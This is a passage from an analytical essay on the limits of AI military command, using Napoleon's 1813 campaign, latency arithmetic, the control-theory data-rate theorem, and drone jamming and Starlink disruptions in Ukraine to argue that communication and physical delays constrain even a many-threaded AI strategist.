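A simulation could score the plans even if it is not very accurate. Suppose an AI writes 100 plans whose real quality varies with a standard deviation of ten points, and a simulator scores each with a random error that has the same standard deviation. By the formula above, a perfect scorer would find a plan about 25 points better than average. The imperfect simulator would pick one that is on average about 18 points better, but would overrate it at about 35. The commander gets most of the benefit but greatly overestimates the plan's chances. This is a good argument for the pessimists, who need only a rough checker to make use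 of many threads.

Writing more plans and scoring them in a simulator helps only if the simulator's errors are random. If the simulator assumes that the enemy will stand and fight, it scores every plan that depends on a decisive battle too highly, and writing more plans only produces more overrated ones. That assumption would have been false in 1813, when the allied armies had agreed to retreat whenever Napoleon came near.

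An opponent also makes it harder to build on earlier results. Once a lemma is proved in Lean, a thousand agents can rely on it indefinitely, but in a campaign the enemy can retake a captured bridge or block a road that was clear that morning. Threads therefore have to keep checking that earlier results still hold.

The game-playing programs AlphaStar and OpenAI Five beat professionals. Every game they played had a clear result, and they could practise as often as their developers wished. An AI commander could also practise against copies of itself, but relying on this would be risky, as DORA showed in Diplomacy. Its habits worked best when the other players were also copies of DORA.

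Real campaigns provide far fewer results, and these are hard to interpret. Napoleon could not tell from the defeat at Grossbeeren whether the plan was bad, Oudinot had handled it badly, or the enemy was stronger than he thought, and Keefe and Leggiere still disagree about such questions.

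## Delay and lost communication between the front and the commander

A strategist learns how a battle went only when the report arrives, and the orders sent in reply take time to travel back. More attention at headquarters does not shorten either delay. The delays matter more when they are long compared with the time spent thinking, and that ratio has changed greatly since 1813.

### Where the time goes

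Latency, the delay between an event and the response to it, has four parts:

latency = report + decision + order + execution.

Execution is the time troops need to do what the order tells them, such as marching to a new position.

Suppose that in 1813 a courier needs 24 hours to bring news from a distant army to Dresden, Napoleon needs 4 hours to decide, and another courier needs 24 hours to take the order back. The army starts to move 52 hours after the event. A strategist who thought instantly would save 4 of those hours. In Amdahl's law, the couriers are the sequential part, so faster thinking could speed up the response by at most a factor of 52/48, or about 8%.

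Now replace the couriers with a link that takes five seconds each way.

| Step | Couriers, 4 hours' thought | Couriers, instant thought | Modern link, 4 hours' thought | Modern link, instant thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 24 hours | 24 hours | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Decision | 4 hours | 0 | 4 hours | 0 |
| Order | 24 hours | 24 hours | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Total until the troops start to move | 52 hours | 48 hours | about 4 hours | 10 seconds |
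| Total after a day's march | 76 hours | 72 hours | about 28 hours | about 24 hours |

Thinking takes up 8% of the time before the troops move when couriers carry the messages, but 99.9% with the modern link. Faster thought is therefore far more valuable with the modern link, at least until the march begins.

Parallel attention also means that fronts don't have to queue for a decision. If three fronts report at the same moment and a serial commander gives each of them four hours, the last one waits twelve hours. Three copies of an AI that think no faster than he does would answer all three in four hours. This cuts the last front's wait from 60 hours to 52 with couriers, and from twelve hours to four with the modern link.

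Armies have already saved a lot of time where slow analysis caused the delay. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) describes the US Army's Maven Smart System, which finds military equipment in images. Turning satellite images into strike recommendations once took 12 hours and now takes less than a minute.

### Why old news misleads

Delay also makes a decision worse, because the situation keeps changing while the news travels. Suppose a scout places an enemy column to within 100 metres, and the error in that estimate doubles every six hours. After t hours it has grown by a factor of

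2^(t/6).

The error doubles eight times in 48 hours, a factor of 256, so the column could be 25.6 kilometres from its reported position. After 52 hours the factor is about 406 and the error is about 41 kilometres. Instant thought would therefore cut the error by more than a third while saving only 8% of the time, but the commander would still be aiming at a place the enemy might have left a day earlier.

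Better scouting does little to offset this delay. If the error in the commander's information doubles every six hours, a scout who is twice as accurate gains the commander only six hours, and making up for 48 hours would take a scout 256 times as accurate. Better forecasting helps much more. If a strategist predicts the enemy's movements well enough that the error doubles only every twelve hours, it grows 16-fold over 48 hours instead of 256-fold. The pessimists can fairly say that an AI with many threads could use them for forecasting and so suffer less from slow couriers than Napoleon did.

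The six-hour doubling time is only an illustration. A column on a road can stray no further than it can march, so the error in its reported position grows roughly in proportion to time. Errors grow faster when one event sets off another, as when one corps retreats and exposes its neighbour. In either case the error stops growing once the enemy could be anywhere in the theatre, and by then the report is worthless.

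### The data-rate theorem

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, has an exact result about how much information a controller needs. A system, such as a broom balanced on a hand, is *unstable* if small errors grow until someone corrects them.

Suppose headquarters knows that a front line lies somewhere in a band one kilometre wide, and this uncertainty doubles each day. After a day the band is two kilometres wide. With the answer to a single yes-or-no question, or one *bit*, headquarters can learn which half contains the line, which brings the uncertainty back to one kilometre. If the uncertainty quadrupled each day, headquarters would need two bits to pick out the right quarter of a band four kilometres wide.

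In general, let λ be the factor by which the error grows in each step (a different quantity from the λ in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model). A message of R bits can distinguish 2ᴿ cases, so after one step and one message an uncertainty of width W becomes

λW / 2ᴿ.

It stays bounded only if 2ᴿ is at least λ, which means that R is at least log₂ λ. A system may have several *modes*, independent ways in which it can drift, each with its own growth factor. The *data-rate theorem* adds up their needs:

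R ≥ Σ log₂ |λᵢ|, summed over the modes with |λᵢ| > 1.

Modes with a factor below one are stable and need no bits, because their errors shrink on their own. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports that several researchers proved versions of this result for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes.

With two modes that grow by factors of 2 and 4, the controller needs 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. Together the modes multiply the number of possible situations by eight, and three bits distinguish exactly eight cases. With only two bits, that number would double at each step and be 1,024 times as large after ten steps.

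More computing power cannot replace the missing bits. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) explains that the minimum data rate depends only on the product of the unstable growth factors, here 2 × 4 = 8, and not on the controller's computing power. A controller with a thousand threads could work out exactly which situations are possible, but it would still have to guess which one is real.

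The minimum is very low, however. A one-page letter holds thousands of bits, so Napoleon's couriers brought him far more than three a day. Even 10,000 squads, each with an error that doubled every minute, would need only 10,000 bits a minute in total, or about 167 a second, which a satellite link carries easily. The theorem therefore limits a modern commander mainly when the link fails, because with no bits arriving, a single unstable mode is enough for the situation to get out of control.

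If the error doubles between messages and each message has a probability p of being lost, the average squared error stays finite only if p is below 25%. A run of k lost messages has a probability of about pᵏ and multiplies the error by 2ᵏ, and so its square by 4ᵏ. The average squared error therefore behaves like the sum of (4p)ᵏ. *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels* (Okano and Ishii, 2012) gives the general rule, under which the tolerable loss also depends on the product of the unstable growth factors.

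Sending messages more often lets the controller tolerate more losses. With six messages in the time the error takes to double, the error grows by only 12% between messages, and the controller can tolerate losing up to 79% of them. But this calculation assumes that messages are lost independently, and an enemy who jams a link can block every message for hours.

Even below the limit, a noisy link leads to occasional large errors. If one message in ten gets lost, an error 8 times the usual size requires three losses in a row, which happens about one time in a thousand. An error 16 times the usual size happens about one time in ten thousand. Each doubling of the error makes it only ten times rarer, whereas under a normal distribution errors that large would practically never happen. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that this pattern, called a power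 law, is the best anyone can achieve over a broad class of noisy links. The second part of the same work finds that in systems with several modes, each unstable mode needs its own reliable stream of messages.

War is not a linear system, so a general cannot use these formulas to calculate how many reports he needs. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* also notes that for nonlinear systems, staying close to one chosen state and recovering from any state are fundamentally different problems. The basic reason for the limit is that a controller cannot tell apart situations that produce the same messages, and this applies to war as well.

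### Copies that need no orders

The pessimists can reasonably reply that an AI does not have to steer the fronts from a distance, because it can put a copy of itself on each one. Each copy gets news from local scouts and gives orders to troops it can reach directly. In the 1813 example, a copy in Silesia that thought no faster than Napoleon could respond to an event there in 4 hours instead of 52. The bits that the data-rate theorem requires for controlling the local situation would travel a few kilometres instead of several hundred.

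News from elsewhere would still be late. If the link fails for two days, the copy still has current information about Silesia, but on the assumption used above, its errors about the rest of the war grow 256-fold. It can fight its own battle well without knowing whether the battle is still worth fighting. If its last order was to hold a town until another army arrives, and headquarters then sends that army somewhere else, the copy might lose a corps defending the town for nothing.

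Central command therefore turns into delegation whenever the link is cut. Headquarters can no longer cancel an order, move the copy's troops or find out whether the copy still exists, and two copies out of contact may claim the same reserve. Headquarters has to decide in advance how much a cut-off copy may do. An enemy can paralyse a front by jamming its link if the copy there has too little authority, but a copy with too much may carry on with a plan that headquarters has abandoned.

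The US Army's answer to delayed or lost communication is *mission command*, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Matei and Reed explain that this requires competent subordinates who share a way of thinking and can see the mission's purpose without further explanation. Copies of one model share a way of thinking from the start. A copy beside Ney in September 1813 could have considered why Napoleon wanted to meet at Luckau and what he would want if nobody came.

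Copies would thus be unusually good delegates, and an army that used them would lose much less than Napoleon did when a courier failed to arrive. Matei and Reed also warn that senior commanders who can see everything through sensors and AI may be tempted to direct every small action themselves, so that subordinates lose the habit of deciding. An AI headquarters that controlled everything while its links worked would likewise need to keep its copies at the front ready to take over if those links failed.

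A full copy also needs a computer that can run it. A truck at a corps headquarters could carry a powerful one, but a cheap drone cannot. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that Ukrainian developers train small models so that they can run on small, inexpensive chips. The program at the very front is then much simpler than the strategist at headquarters.

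### Jammed drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine since Russia's 2022 invasion provides the best current evidence about lost links. Both armies use large numbers of drones that operators steer by radio, and each tries to jam the other's signals.

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian team that flew small explosive drones, using goggles to see through the drone's camera. Jajcay (2025) reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that 43% of the team's sorties hit their target, while 31% failed because of enemy jamming. Another 3% failed because Ukraine's own jammers came on without warning, and at least 3% because of interference from other drones. If missions the team had to refuse count as failures, the success rate falls to between 20 and 30%. Jajcay considered the unreliable radio link the greatest obstacle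 by far. Even without jamming, a drone often lost its connection near the ground, where hills and buildings blocked the signal.

One response is to have a small computer on the drone steer the final approach after the operator finds and confirms the target, so that the drone can continue even if the link fails. CSIS reports that this raises the success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%, so that a target takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures draw on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who have reasons to be optimistic. Jajcay's team already hit 43% of its targets without such guidance, so a skilled team would probably gain less.

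Onboard guidance also removes the lag in the operators' signals, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds. A target vehicle travelling at 64 kilometres an hour covers 36 to 53 metres in that time, so the operator is steering towards a place it has already left. A better pilot can partly correct for this by predicting the vehicle's path, but a computer on the drone doesn't have to correct for signal lag.

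A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that his strike on an apparent tank 20 kilometres away would have been impossible without this AI guidance (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). Axe reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that the technology spread widely on short-range drones in 2025, and that longer-range drones equipped with it began relentless attacks on Russian supply convoys in spring 2026. Axe thinks the technology has largely solved the problem Jajcay described.

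Another response to jamming is to fly drones that trail an optical fibre back to the operator, which no jammer can affect. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that these make up 70% of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Jajcay, who had not flown them himself, wrote in 2025 that the fibre can snag, that the drone cannot easily circle or turn back, and that ten kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price.

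Both responses support the pessimists' claim that decisions can move to the front. But in Ukraine only the last seconds of a decision have moved there, and a person still chooses the target.

Russia seems to have gone further with its V2U drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian specialists who examined the drone found no equipment for contact with an operator. It appears to choose its own targets and to co-ordinate with other drones by recognising markings painted on them. Because it has no operator link, an enemy cannot stop it by jamming that link, and nobody can call it back after launch. CSIS notes that Russia has kept using it despite civilian casualties.

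### When the satellites go quiet

Satellite links matter more for command than the drones' radios do. Ukrainian units talk to each other and control some of their drones through Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, and its military version, Starshield.

On the night of 24 July 2025 a software failure at SpaceX shut down Starlink along the whole front for two and a half hours. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025) quotes the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who said that crews flew combat missions without video and used attack drones for reconnaissance. The founder of OCHI, which collects video from thousands of drone crews in one place, said that commanding units through remote computers was a "huge risk" and that without an internet connection the ability to fight was "practically gone". An AI that read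 every front's reports in a distant data centre would run the same risk, however many reports it could read at once.

Russian forces lost Starlink altogether in February 2026, when SpaceX switched off every terminal in Ukraine that the Ukrainian defence ministry had not approved. BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) reports that Russian units fell back on wires and on radio, which Ukrainian soldiers found easier to listen to. Volunteers from the Ukrainian group InformNapalm tricked Russian soldiers into revealing the details of 2,425 terminals by offering to reconnect them. Ukrainian artillery and drones then attacked many of the terminals near the front. One Ukrainian drone operator guessed that the Russians had lost half their capacity to attack. Another soldier said it was "a total game-changer" to get an order through even five or ten seconds before the enemy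 did.

The effect of losing Starlink on Russian command is disputed. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, wrote in *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 11, 2026* that Ukrainian forces were probably taking advantage of the loss, and of Russia's blocking of the messaging service Telegram, to make local counterattacks. It also found in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that the loss of Starlink was already weakening Russian strikes on Ukrainian supply lines.

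But some Ukrainian soldiers told the BBC that they noticed little difference, or thought that the weather and troop rotations might explain the change. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for Feb. 9-13, 2026* (2026) examined video from the eastern part of the Zaporizhzhia front, where Russian drones were still spotting Ukrainian vehicles in advance. The group concluded that Russian field communications there had not broken down. On this evidence, losing the best link hurt the Russian army most where it steered drones over long distances. Its ground units could still act, partly because they had other links and partly because their officers were with them.

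On 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones began losing their connection above 160 kilometres an hour. In The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026), a Ukrainian corps reports that links sometimes dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres an hour, and that units had to cancel missions. At those speeds, a drone flies about 300 to 670 metres without anyone steering it before the link returns. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) adds that the threshold fell to 60–80 kilometres an hour on 15 October and then rose again.

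The defence minister told reporters that by 24 October the connections were stable at more than 400 kilometres an hour (Blann and Morton, 2026, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown that hobbled its drones*). On 12 November, Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026) reported the Ukrainian president as saying that the limit was back and that units had recorded disruptions along the entire front for several days.

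The disruption most affected interceptor drones, which have to catch Russian jet-powered attack drones. Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, reports Zelensky's statement that the interceptors lost contact with their operators above 100 miles an hour. The effect on ground operations seems to have been smaller, since the commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps called it brief. It is unclear who was responsible. Meduza cites reports that the US administration ordered the October limits, while SpaceX, by Zelensky's account, denied any restriction in November and blamed a technical problem.

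In these cases, a software fault, a company and possibly an allied government disrupted communications, but much of the debate about AI command assumes that only the enemy would attack its links. If a strategist's copies depend on somebody else's satellites, whoever controls those satellites can cut the strategist off from its fronts without using force.

### What a perfect link would not carry

Faster communication brings news of an enemy's decision sooner, but only after the enemy has made it. If Blücher had not decided by the evening of 25 August 1813 whether to attack the next day, a spy in his tent with a modern radio could not have reported his decision. An enemy can also wait to see what the commander does before deciding, as the allied armies did when they retreated from Napoleon.

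When the enemy has not yet decided what to do, parallel attention helps by preparing replies in advance. If the enemy has three options on each of three fronts, there are 27 combinations (3 × 3 × 3), and 27 threads could each work out a reply to one of them overnight. When news of the enemy's choice arrived, headquarters would only have to look up the matching plan, which would cut decision time almost to zero.

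The reserve still has to stand somewhere in the meantime. Suppose two fronts are two days' march apart. A reserve at one front can meet an attack there at once but needs two days to reach the other. A reserve halfway between them needs one day to reach either. If the enemy chose a front at random, the average delay would be one day for both positions. But an enemy who can see the reserve will attack the front it is far from, so halfway is better, and no plan can reduce the delay below a day.

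Other delays come from physical work, which takes just as long even if the commander knows everything at once. Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes to get from a request to a strike in perfect conditions, while a good mortar crew could hit a target in less than five. A quarter of the drones could not take off because of a fault. In winter it was dark for 14 hours a day, and few drones had night vision.

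Marches take much longer. If the troops in the 1813 example needed three days to reach the threatened place, the whole response would take 124 hours, and Napoleon's thinking would take only 4 of them, or about 3%. A modern link would cut the total to 76 hours, and adding instant thought would cut it to 72. An AI could find a shorter route or a better timetable, but the men and horses would still have to cover the distance.

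Production is even slower. According to Cook, Russia was on track to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November 2026, twelve times as many as in August, and the interceptors needed to shoot them down have to be built. CSIS reports that Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, out of nearly two million, or about one in 200. The software already existed, but fitting one company's guidance kit to a new type of drone took several weeks to a month because engineers had to adjust each design by hand.
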